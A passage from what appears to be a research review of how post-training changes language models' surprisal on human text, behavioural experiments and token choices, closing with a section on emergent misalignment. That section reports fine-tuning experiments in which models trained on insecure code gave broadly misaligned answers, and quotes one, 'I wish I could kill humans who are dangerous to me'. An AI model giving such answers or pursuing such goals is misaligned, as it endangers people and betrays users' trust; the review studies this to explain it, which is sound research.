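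### Perplexity on nine collections of text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and first-version OLMo base models with that of the chat models made from them. The texts came from nine collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with assistants. The chat models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations. Some of the papers and news stories were newer than the models, so forgetting memorised text can't fully explain the difference.

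Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on text from each collection. The chat models still predicted the text worse than the base models did, so further training didn't easily undo the change. One of these chat models was Llama 2-Chat, so the lower chat-model figure that Juzek and Ward reported for human abstracts is even less likely to be an average surprisal.

The chat models were much more confident on their own output than on human text. They gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own output, while the base models stayed well below 0.7 on both their own output and human text. On human text, the chat models gave a non-negligible probability (above one in 100 million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did. A model can therefore have higher surprisal on human text without making narrower predictions, if it spreads its probability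 over the wrong words.

### Professional short stories and the models' continuations

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, asked whether language models write more predictable fiction than people do. The human stories came from *The New Yorker* and from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers wrote in workshops.

For each sentence of a story, the model is given all the preceding text and scores the author's sentence. From the same starting point, it also generates a continuation with the same number of tokens, which is scored using the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Repeating this through each story gave about 32,000 pairs of sentences. The models sampled from all possible tokens at a temperature of 1, and none used a chat template.

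The study covers 28 models. Eleven base models have a matching chat version: three sizes of OLMo 2, two of OLMo 3, three of Gemma 3, and one each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. Both OLMo 3 models and Qwen3 also have a reasoning version, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. In this experiment, the reasoning models continued the story directly.

Sui reports the result mainly as the ratio of the human sentence's surprisal to that of the model's own continuation. For OLMo 2 7B on *New Yorker* stories, the ratio rises from 2.18 in the base model to 3.02 in the chat model. This increase alone doesn't show that the human text's surprisal rose, because the ratio can rise either when human writing becomes less predictable to the model or when the model's own writing becomes more predictable.

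In this case, the model's surprisal on its own continuations fell from 1.11 to 0.91 nats per token, while its estimated surprisal on the human text rose from 2.40 to 2.70, or by about an eighth. The estimate is the model's score on its own text plus the gap between human and model text, which grew from 1.29 to 1.79. The table shows the same calculation for all eleven pairs on the *New Yorker* stories. All values except the ratio are in nats per token.

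| Model | Ratio, base to chat | Own continuation, base to chat | Gap, base to chat | Human text, base to chat (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 to 3.02 | 1.11 to 0.91 | 1.29 to 1.79 | 2.40 to 2.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.19 to 2.50 | 1.07 to 0.98 | 1.25 to 1.42 | 2.32 to 2.40 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 to 2.32 | 1.04 to 0.97 | 1.16 to 1.26 | 2.20 to 2.23 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 to 3.33 | 1.16 to 0.91 | 1.37 to 2.08 | 2.53 to 2.99 |
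| OLMo 3 32B | 2.16 to 3.00 | 1.09 to 0.88 | 1.24 to 1.72 | 2.33 to 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 to 2.13 | 1.10 to 1.21 | 1.27 to 1.33 | 2.37 to 2.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.22 to 3.27 | 1.19 to 0.89 | 1.40 to 2.00 | 2.59 to 2.89 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.13 to 2.08 | 1.06 to 1.10 | 1.17 to 1.15 | 2.23 to 2.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 to 3.92 | 1.14 to 0.76 | 1.36 to 2.18 | 2.50 to 2.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.16 to 3.27 | 1.11 to 0.81 | 1.23 to 1.82 | 2.34 to 2.63 |
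| Gemma 3 27B | 2.34 to 3.61 | 0.99 to 0.74 | 1.27 to 1.87 | 2.26 to 2.61 |

The last column is approximate because the published figures are medians, and the median of a sum may not equal the sum of the medians. Multiplying the ratio by the model's own score gives an estimate that agrees to within about 0.06 nats.

The table also shows that surprisal and predictive entropy can move in opposite directions. A model's average surprisal on its own samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, estimates its predictive entropy while writing. Yang and colleagues use this estimate to calculate branching factors for long answers. After post-training, it fell in nine of the eleven pairs, and the estimated surprisal of human text rose in all nine. In OLMo 2 7B, for example, predictive entropy fell by about 0.2 nats per token while surprisal on human prose rose by about 0.3. Cao and colleagues found the same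 general pattern in other chat models.

Reasoning versions gave similar results. For OLMo 3 7B, the estimated surprisal of *New Yorker* text is 2.5 nats in the base model, 3.0 in the chat model and 2.8 in the reasoning model. For the 32B version, the figures are 2.3, 2.6 and 2.5. For Qwen3 4B, they are 2.6, 2.9 and 2.9.

### Other kinds of writing

The workshop stories in Tell-Me-A-Story were more predictable than the *New Yorker* stories, by about 0.2 nats per token under the base models. Post-training had much the same effect on them, raising their estimated surprisal from 2.16 to 2.48 in OLMo 2 7B. The increases across the eleven pairs ranged from 0.02 in Mistral Small to 0.50 in OLMo 3 7B.

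Sui also tested eight chat models on student essays, Reuters news and amateur stories from Reddit. The median ratio of human to model surprisal was 3.07 for essays, 3.31 for news and 3.11 for stories, so the gap is not specific to fiction. This part of the study included no base models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from post-training.

Fiction did stand out on another measure, the amount by which the preceding text lowers a sentence's average surprisal. This reduction was larger for the models' own sentences than for human ones, by 2.15 nats per token in stories, compared with 1.71 in essays and 1.73 in news. Sui takes this as evidence that the models rely too heavily on what a story has already established.

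### How far to trust the fiction scores

A model predicts its own writing better than it predicts other text. To measure this effect, Sui had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score the human stories and the continuations written by four other chat models. The human text still had higher surprisal in every comparison, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16. Most of the original twofold to fourfold difference therefore came from each model scoring its own output.

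This check also casts doubt on the absolute values. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the human *New Yorker* text a median surprisal of 3.11 nats per token, but the main results imply about 2.54 for the same model and stories. The difference of 0.57 nats is unexplained and larger than any base-to-chat change in the last column of the table, so the direction of those changes is better supported than their size.

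Another problem is that the software returned exact probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Sui gave any other token the log probability of the 20th token minus 2 nats. This probably understates the surprisal of human text, because many of those tokens are much less probable than this estimate.

The rule can overstate the difference between a base model and its chat version. Suppose the 20th token has a surprisal of 7 nats under the base model and 9 under the chat model. A rare word outside both models' lists would score 9 and 11 nats, even if its true surprisal were 12 under both. Part of the estimated increase could therefore come from narrower predictions near the top of the list rather than a change in the probability of the author's word. Exact probabilities for every token would remove this uncertainty.

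### Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small

The ratio barely changes in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, for different reasons. In Llama 3.1, surprisal rose by about 7% on human text and 10% on the model's own continuations, which nearly cancel in the ratio. The chat model still predicts the human stories worse than the base model does, so Llama 3.1 fits the general pattern of rising surprisal on human text but is an exception to the narrowing of predictions.

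In Mistral Small, neither score changed much. The score on human text rose from about 2.23 to 2.25 nats, too little to be meaningful given the uncertainty in the estimates. OLMo 2 32B showed a third pattern, in which its predictions narrowed on its own text, raising the ratio, but its surprisal on human text rose by only about 0.03 nats.

Model size may explain some of this variation. In OLMo 2, the estimated increase on human text shrinks from 0.30 nats at 7B to 0.08 at 13B and 0.03 at 32B. In Gemma 3, the increase doesn't fall steadily with size: it is 0.44 nats for the smallest model, 0.29 for the middle one and 0.35 for the largest. Developers also use different data and methods, and this comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of size.

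These exceptions show that post-training doesn't always make human text much less predictable. They also mean that researchers have to measure the size of the effect for each pair of models, because a result from one model family may not apply to another.

### Predicting human behaviour in experiments

Surprisal can also measure how well a model predicts people's actions, if a transcript records them as text. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of behavioural experiments. The tasks include gambles, economic games, memory tests, moral dilemmas, logical problems and judgments about language.

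Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, for example, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for English words and another for non-words. The model reads the instructions, the strings and the person's earlier responses. At each response, the researchers record the negative log-likelihood, or surprisal, of what the person did. If a response spans several tokens, they add up the surprisals. They then average over responses, leaving out the instructions and other text.

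Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores) and averaged these values across experiments. A positive value means that post-training made human responses more surprising to the model.

| Type of post-trained model | Average Cohen's d |
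|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision (also processes images) | 0.07 |

By convention, even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the instruct model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. But the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison, so the effect is consistent.

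Binz and colleagues used no chat template for the main results, even for models that have one, because this gave better predictions. Adding the default templates made the instruct models' predictions consistently worse, most of all in the Qwen3 family. The missing template therefore doesn't explain why the post-trained models performed worse than the base models.

The difference was larger in newer Qwen models. For instruct versions, the average Cohen's d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. This suggests that Qwen's newer post-training changes the models more, although we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training is responsible. Cohen's d can also grow if the scores become less spread out, so the difference in nats may not have grown eightfold as d did.

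Post-training had a negative effect in every type of experiment, with the largest effects in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human mistakes and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

Further training can also improve models at this task. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, predicted responses in new kinds of experiment better than its base model did (d = 0.28). The effect of training depends on the behaviour it rewards or demonstrates.

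### Whether post-trained models are only more certain

People's choices vary, so a model that becomes too certain can score worse even if its top prediction stays the same. In an invented example, 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. The base model gives A a probability of 0.7, and the chat model gives it 0.95.

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal when a person chooses A (nats) | 0.36 | 0.05 |
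| Surprisal when a person chooses B (nats) | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Average surprisal (nats) | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of the most probable answer | 70% | 70% |

The chat model's average surprisal is much higher because it is very confident in the 30% of cases where it is wrong. Its accuracy is unchanged because A is still its most probable answer. If post-training only made the model more certain, surprisal would rise but accuracy would not fall.

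Binz and colleagues tested this on the experiments in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The post-trained models had higher surprisal than their base models and were also less accurate. Greater certainty therefore can't be the only cause. Post-training must also have changed which response had the highest probability.

Li and colleagues used similar reasoning on ordinary text. They counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the correct one, a measure that doesn't change if the model only becomes more confident. Llama 2-Chat ranked the correct tokens lower than its base model did.

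Neither test shows how much of the rise in surprisal comes from overconfidence. A researcher could estimate this by setting each model's temperature to best predict a separate set of human responses, then comparing the models again. Any remaining difference would have to come from something other than the overall level of confidence.

### Games that chat models predict better

Some human choices seem to become easier for models to predict after post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predict people's choices. The chat model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. But in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the base model did better in 213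 of 235 valid comparisons.

The same reversal occurred within the longer games. The chat model did better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round of bargaining, but the base model did better in 82 of 86 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do according to standard theories. This helps when people have no history with an opponent, but not when they retaliate or respond to earlier offers.

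These results differ from those of Binz and colleagues, who found a negative effect in every type of experiment. The studies use some of the same one-shot games, but their different measures may explain the disagreement. Shapira and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's probabilities and people's choices, which is largely unaffected by overconfidence. If people choose an option 40%, 50% and 60% of the time in three games, a model that predicts 10%, 50% and 90% has a perfect correlation but a higher average surprisal than one that predicts the true rates.

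Another possible reason is that Psych-201 transcripts include a person's earlier responses, so a model can use them even when each game is a separate decision. Scoring the same responses with both measures, with and without the earlier responses in context, would separate these explanations.

### Separating a general shift from a particular behaviour

If a chat model is worse than its base model at predicting human text in general, higher surprisal on one human passage is weak evidence of an effect specific to that passage's content. Suppose a researcher suspects that post-training made OLMo 2 7B less likely to express doubt, and finds that surprisal on human passages expressing doubt rises by 0.30 nats per token from base to chat. This is little support for the suspicion, because the estimated rise on *New Yorker* fiction in general is the same.

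To test the idea, the researcher would need a double difference, the rise in surprisal on these passages minus the rise on similar passages that don't express doubt. If surprisal on the similar passages rose by 0.50 nats, for example, post-training would have made the doubtful passages more probable relative to them, even though surprisal rose on both.

The control passages, like the control swaps for focal words, should be about as improbable under the base model as the passages they are compared with. The researcher must also score both sets with the same pair of models, because the general shift on *New Yorker* stories ranges from about 0.02 nats in Mistral Small to 0.46 in OLMo 3 7B.

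## Which words carry the difference between two models

Very different changes to individual words can produce the same average. Suppose a chat model's total surprisal on a 100-word text is 10 bits higher than its base model's, an average of 0.1 bits per word. Post-training may have made every word about 7% less probable, which adds 0.1 bits to each. Or it may have left the probabilities of 98 words unchanged and made the other two words 32 times less probable, which adds 5 bits to each. The first pattern suggests that the chat model is slightly worse at predicting this kind of text in general, while the second suggests that something about those two words caused the difference.

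The scores of individual words can tell these cases apart. For each word, compute

change = surprisal under the chat model − surprisal under the base model.

The changes add up to the difference between the two total scores. Their median is 0.1 bits in the first case and zero in the second. A researcher can also sort the words into groups and work out how much each group adds to the average:

contribution = the group's share of all words × the average change within the group.

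If names and numbers make up 10% of a text and their scores rise by 2 bits on average, they add 0.2 bits per word to the text's average. If linking words such as "however" make up 5% and their scores fall by 4 bits, they subtract 0.2. The average then stays the same, even though post-training changed the scores of 15% of the words.

Juzek and Ward could have applied this to their abstracts, because they already had a list of focal words. A researcher without such a list first has to find the groups.

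### Finding groups of words with BehaviorBox

*BehaviorBox*, by Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, presents a method for finding which words account for the difference between two models. They used about 80 million words from six collections of text, including old books from Project Gutenberg. They calculated each word's surprisal under both models with the simple rule that Pimentel and Meister corrected, so some of that surprisal may belong to a neighbouring word.

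Next, a separate model called Longformer turns each word in its context into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar embeddings, so "were" gets a different embedding in "if you were" than in "they were late". Tjuatja and Neubig append the word's two probabilities to the list, which makes 770 numbers. They also scale up the probabilities so that the other 768 numbers don't outweigh them.

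A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network with two halves, is then trained to find recurring patterns in these lists. The encoder converts each list into the strengths of 3,000 features and keeps only the strongest, about 50 per word on average. The decoder approximates the original 770 numbers from those features. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt list, so each feature has to capture something that many words share. Because the list includes the probabilities, a feature can combine a kind of word with a gap between the two models' probabilities.

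For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig take up to 50 of the words that activate it most. They keep the group if the two models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or their surprisals by more than 1 nat (1.44 bits). A uniform shift of 0.1 bits would fail both tests, since making a word 7% less probable lowers its probability by at most 0.07. The method can detect large changes on particular kinds of words, but not a small change on every word.

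Finally, the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads up to 20 words from each group in context, decides whether they belong together, and writes a label. It checks the label in a second pass. Tjuatja and Neubig then corrected inaccurate labels by hand and discarded groups that made no sense.

### Differences between base and chat models

The rise in perplexity already mentioned for Llama 2 7B equals 0.50 bits per word, and the rise for the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B is 0.38 bits. Yet the Llama chat model predicted 17 of the 26 groups better than the base model. The table gives some examples, with the published differences converted to bits. A negative change means the chat model predicted the words better, and the last column gives the share of words that changed in the same direction as the median.

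| Words in the group (Llama 2 7B) | Median change, base to chat (bits) | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| "by" before the name of a library or archive, in notes on a document's source | +9.4 | 100% |
| Words for location, direction or movement in stories | +3.9 | 100% |
| Tabs before dialogue or a transition in a story | −15.9 | 100% |
| "were" in phrases such as "if you were" | −0.6 | 76% |
| Commas before a name or form of address in dialogue | −0.4 | 84% |
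| "with a" before a facial expression | −0.3 | 94% |
| Exclamation marks after emotional statements | −0.3 | 86% |

Tjuatja and Neubig conclude from groups like these that chat models are better at conversational phrases. Several of the groups involve dialogue, but mostly in stories, and most of the gains are small.

The gains may also have a more general cause. Based on rough estimates from the published medians, the probability of "with a" before a facial expression rose from about 0.66 to 0.83, and the probability of the exclamation marks rose from about 0.42 to 0.53. These words were already likely under the base model, and narrower predictions tend to make likely words even more likely. So post-training could have produced these gains without teaching the model anything specific about dialogue.

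The base model's biggest advantage was on the word "by" before a library's name, which it gave a probability of about 0.95, compared with about 0.001 from the chat model. Narrowing alone can't explain this, because it would have made such a probable word even more probable. Perhaps the base model had memorised the standard notices in which this wording appears and chat training weakened the memory, but nobody has tested this.

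The 7B and 13B base versions of Llama 2 also differ by about 13 bits on some tabs in stories, in favour of the smaller model. A large gap on tabs can therefore occur without post-training, which is why a comparison between two base models is a useful control.

The OLMo 2 results support the dialogue explanation less. The DPO model was better on only two of nine groups: "so much the" before a comparative (as in "so much the better") and requests to "have a word with" someone. The base model was better on the other seven, including "said" after a line of dialogue in fiction.

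The number of groups is a poor measure of the overall difference. The 26 Llama groups contain at most 1,300 of the 80 million words. Even if each of those words had changed by 16 bits, they would account for only about 0.05% of the total difference. Several groups are also near-duplicates, including three about double commas in parish records. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 base models of the same size have almost equal perplexity, but comparing them produced the most groups.

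### How well the groups hold up

The high percentages in the last column of the table aren't independent confirmation, because the autoencoder used the models' probabilities to form the groups and the filter then kept groups with large differences. A stronger test would look for the same kinds of words in new text. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also produced a partly different set of groups.

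Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether some groups could predict what models write. They compared the 13B base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, using 500 texts that each model generated without a prompt. Of eight predictions about which model would use a word or symbol more often, six were statistically significant. Only three would remain significant after a strict correction for making eight tests. This is some evidence that scores on existing text reflect how models write, but the test didn't compare a base model with its chat version.

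Another option is to look for groups directly in generated text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by comparing different models' answers to the same prompts. This can also reveal overuse that scores on existing text miss.

### Where a chat model's own answers depart from the base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in those answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings.

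Two models can give a word the same rank but different surprisal. In the earlier soup example, both models ranked "hot" first, but its surprisal was much lower under the chat model. Many such small changes could add up to a large difference that a count of ranks would not show.

### Replacing the words a base model is least sure of

If the important differences are concentrated in a few words, supplying those words might be enough to make a base model answer like a chat model. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested this by having a small chat model supply a word wherever the base model is unsure, the same rule as in Yang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3. In *Nudging*, the base model counts as unsure when the probability of its most likely next token falls below a set threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.

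The rule uses uncertainty to predict where the models would disagree. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a threshold of 0.5 identified more than 80% of the positions where Llama 2's 70B base model ranked the chat model's choice below third. Only 11% of all positions fell below that threshold.

In most tests, about 10% of the tokens in the final answers came from the small chat model. On a set of open-ended instructions, the share was 5.5% for Gemma 2, 15.7% for Llama 2 and 17.9% for OLMo. Most of the inserted words were formatting, such as "1.", or openings and transitions, such as "Great", "Here" and "So". The method inserts whole words because the base model often turned a lone "Sure" token from the chat model into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

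These are the average scores on eleven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, common sense, simple symbolic puzzles and general knowledge:

| Models | Large base | Small chat | Large base with nudging | Large chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The combination beat both of its component models in every family and came close to or passed the large chat model. The most striking case was a set of puzzles where the model must give the last letters of several words. Gemma's large base model solved 6.7% of these and its small chat model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. The base model evidently had abilities that didn't show when it answered alone.

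However, the low base scores partly reflect a failure to answer in a usable form. In one example, Gemma's base model responded to a subtraction problem by listing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on past 80, with nothing in between. The inserted words also sometimes include content, because when the small chat model is about to finish, the method adds that model's whole ending, up to 16 tokens, which can contain the answer.

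Llama 3 was an exception. Its 70B base model scored 39.7% on GSM8K without nudging and 68.5% with it, but the small chat model alone scored 73.3%. Fei and colleagues think this is because Llama 3's post-training also strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding. If so, a few stylistic words can't reproduce all the effects of post-training.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) also found mixed results in *To Intervene or Not*. They tested nudging with nine models on six datasets, and it helped some model pairs and harmed others. Pairs did worse when the guiding model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Capping replacements at 15% made difficult pairs do even worse, so frequent replacement seems to be a sign of poor guidance, not the cause of the problem.

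### Swapping words in both directions

Nudging chooses positions where the base model is uncertain, which may not be where post-training had the most effect. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses positions where the two models' predictions differ most. It compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The predictions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for one trained version, and at more than 83% for another whose training allowed larger changes.

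They then swapped tokens in both directions on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When the first trained version supplied about 4% of the tokens, the base model's accuracy rose from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. When the base model supplied about 5% of the trained model's tokens, the trained model's accuracy fell from 25.5% back to about 8%. Nudging has no equivalent of this second swap, which shows that the trained model's performance depended on those token choices.

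Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable to a human reader. The important positions didn't correspond to a fixed list of words. "The" was among the most common tokens where the two models differed greatly, but the models barely differed at the great majority of its occurrences. A breakdown by word alone would average these cases together, which is a reason to group words by context, as *BehaviorBox* does.

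### Tracing a word back to its training

None of these methods identifies the training data or step that changed a word's probability. Lin and colleagues found that words such as "However" and "Here" shifted in Llama 2-Chat, which had supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and also in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning. A shift in these words therefore doesn't show which kind of training made them more probable.

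Meng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same contrast on reasoning and mathematics tasks. But in Meng and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning used another model's reasoning, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers, so the source of the training text may explain part of the contrast.

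A researcher could look for the training stage that produced a difference by using *BehaviorBox* to pick out a group of words, then following them through an open model's training stages, as with the single-word swaps. Finding the training data responsible takes more computation. A developer who wanted to know whether certain example answers made "However" more probable would have to repeat the fine-tuning without them and score the same text again.

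## A harmful answer scored by base, instruct and misaligned models

The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute, even though researchers carried out the last stage of training themselves and know every example in it, which should make the behaviour one of the easiest to trace to its training. Several studies have used the scores of harmful answers as evidence about the cause.

### Emergent misalignment and its possible causes

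In emergent misalignment, a chat model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered without comment with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

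Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching.

One explanation is that the fine-tuning teaches the model a new tendency to act maliciously, which it applies beyond code. Another is that the base model already had this tendency, safety training suppressed it, and the fine-tuning undoes the safety training. If the second explanation is right, the misaligned model should score harmful answers about the same as the base model does.

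### One wish under three models

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the instruct model on insecure code. Each scored the same answer, taken from the earlier work on GPT-4o. A user asks the assistant to name one thing it wants, and the answer begins "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me".

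The published graph shows the log probability of each token in the answer, with one curve for each model. The instruct model's curve drops sharply as the answer becomes more unethical. The base and misaligned models' curves stay much higher and close together. Giordani concludes that the misaligned model has gone back to behaving like the base model.

All three curves come from a single question and answer. A second comparison, on the same text, lists each model's most probable words after "I wish I could". The instruct model strongly favours words such as "help" and "provide". The base and misaligned models spread their probability more widely, and their lists include "control" and "erase".

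An appendix gives averages over 400 answers from each of nine datasets, four harmless and five harmful. The table shows six of the datasets, with log probabilities converted to total surprisal per answer, presumably in nats.

| Answers | Surprisal: base | Surprisal: instruct | Surprisal: misaligned | Predictive entropy: base | Predictive entropy: instruct | Predictive entropy: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
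| Harmless code | 57.8 | 91.1 | 39.3 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| True answers to factual questions | 43.1 | 77.5 | 33.9 | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Harmless general instructions | 95.3 | 123.9 | 81.9 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Insecure code | 49.7 | 105.4 | 18.3 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Help with harmful requests | 171.2 | 235.3 | 164.7 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Extremely offensive answers | 626.8 | 711.7 | 635.6 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

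The three curves follow the same pattern for harmless text. On average, the instruct model's surprisal is 50% above the base model's on the four harmless datasets and 53% above it on the five harmful ones. Even true answers to factual questions are less probable on average under the instruct model than the base model, which safety training wouldn't explain. Giordani acknowledges that harmless and harmful datasets gave similar results. The curves therefore can't show that the misaligned model lost its safety training in particular.

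The misaligned model also moved further back toward the base model in surprisal than in predictive entropy. On eight of the nine datasets, including all four harmless ones, its surprisal went past the base model's and ended up lower. Its predictive entropy went only 25% to 44% of the way from the instruct model's value to the base model's.

Answer style is a simpler explanation. Instruct models tend to write long, formatted answers, while many answers in these datasets are short and plain. Training on bare code could make short, plain answers more probable, whether or not they are harmful. Nobody has tested this on Giordani's data, but surface features can affect this kind of experiment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the apparently rapid recovery of misaligned models after further training largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

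This comparison lacks a control model fine-tuned on secure code. Betley and colleagues tracked models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code with other log-probability tests, in which the model chooses between set answers. Early in training, the scores changed rapidly in both groups. They began to diverge only after about 40 steps, when the probability of misaligned choices kept rising for insecure code but levelled off or fell for secure code.

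### Evidence from inside the models

Giordani also looked for a return to base behaviour in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. The paper defines an "alignment direction" as the difference between the instruct and base models' average activations on insecure code. Along this direction, the misaligned model is close to the instruct model in early layers but drifts towards the base model from about layer 30. Giordani considers this drift the strongest evidence that safety training eroded. But it also appears on harmless text, and the direction reflects everything that instruct training changed, including the style of answers.

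Another test compared what the instruct model would learn from insecure code with and without a stated educational purpose. For 400 examples of each kind, Giordani computed the gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights. Gradients from the two datasets were often unrelated or opposed, although the code was identical. Part of this opposition comes from the method, which first subtracts the average over all the examples. If the two groups' averages differ at all, this step makes them point in exactly opposite directions.

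*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the same two kinds of data on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without that step. The first training step on either dataset would make harmful answers more probable relative to harmless ones, and the effect was only about 7% larger without the educational purpose. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of sampled answers were misaligned without the educational purpose and 4.5% to 8.0% with it, so the expected difference did not appear. The model's size may be one reason, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

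### Models with no safety training to lose

To test whether emergent misalignment is only a loss of safety training, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which hadn't had such training. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a web-programming task. Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers much more often than those trained on secure code, and more often than instruct models trained on insecure code. The exact rates are uncertain, because a script that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or a misaligned answer.

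Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no examples of refusal. Before further fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version became after the same fine-tuning.

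Pretraining a model to behave better didn't prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took four models pretrained on different data and fine-tuned them on three harmful datasets. All four became misaligned, including one that pretraining had made much less misaligned beforehand. If fine-tuning only restored the behaviour learned in pretraining, better pretraining should have given some protection.

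Other results suggest that loss of safety training contributes to misalignment. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences, and about 5% of their coherent answers were then misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on chemistry answers posted online. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more. Upvoted chemistry answers contain no obvious malice for a model to learn, so weakened safety training is a plausible cause.

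*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a third explanation, which combines parts of the other two. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Post-training selects a helpful assistant, and bad examples then shift the model towards malicious characters. These characters come from pretraining, but the base model does not necessarily adopt them by default.

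Wang and colleagues found an internal "toxic persona" feature that fits this explanation. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did.

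Nadaf found related internal directions in the instruct model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning didn't create them from nothing. Adding them to the model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking them during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Nadaf didn't examine the base model, so it is unknown whether the directions came from pretraining or post-training.

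### Pairing a harmful answer with a harmless one

A harmful answer can become more probable just because fine-tuning made many kinds of answer more probable. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, reduce this problem by scoring two answers to each prompt, one misaligned and one aligned. If q is an answer's average log probability per token (its average surprisal with the sign reversed), the paired score S is

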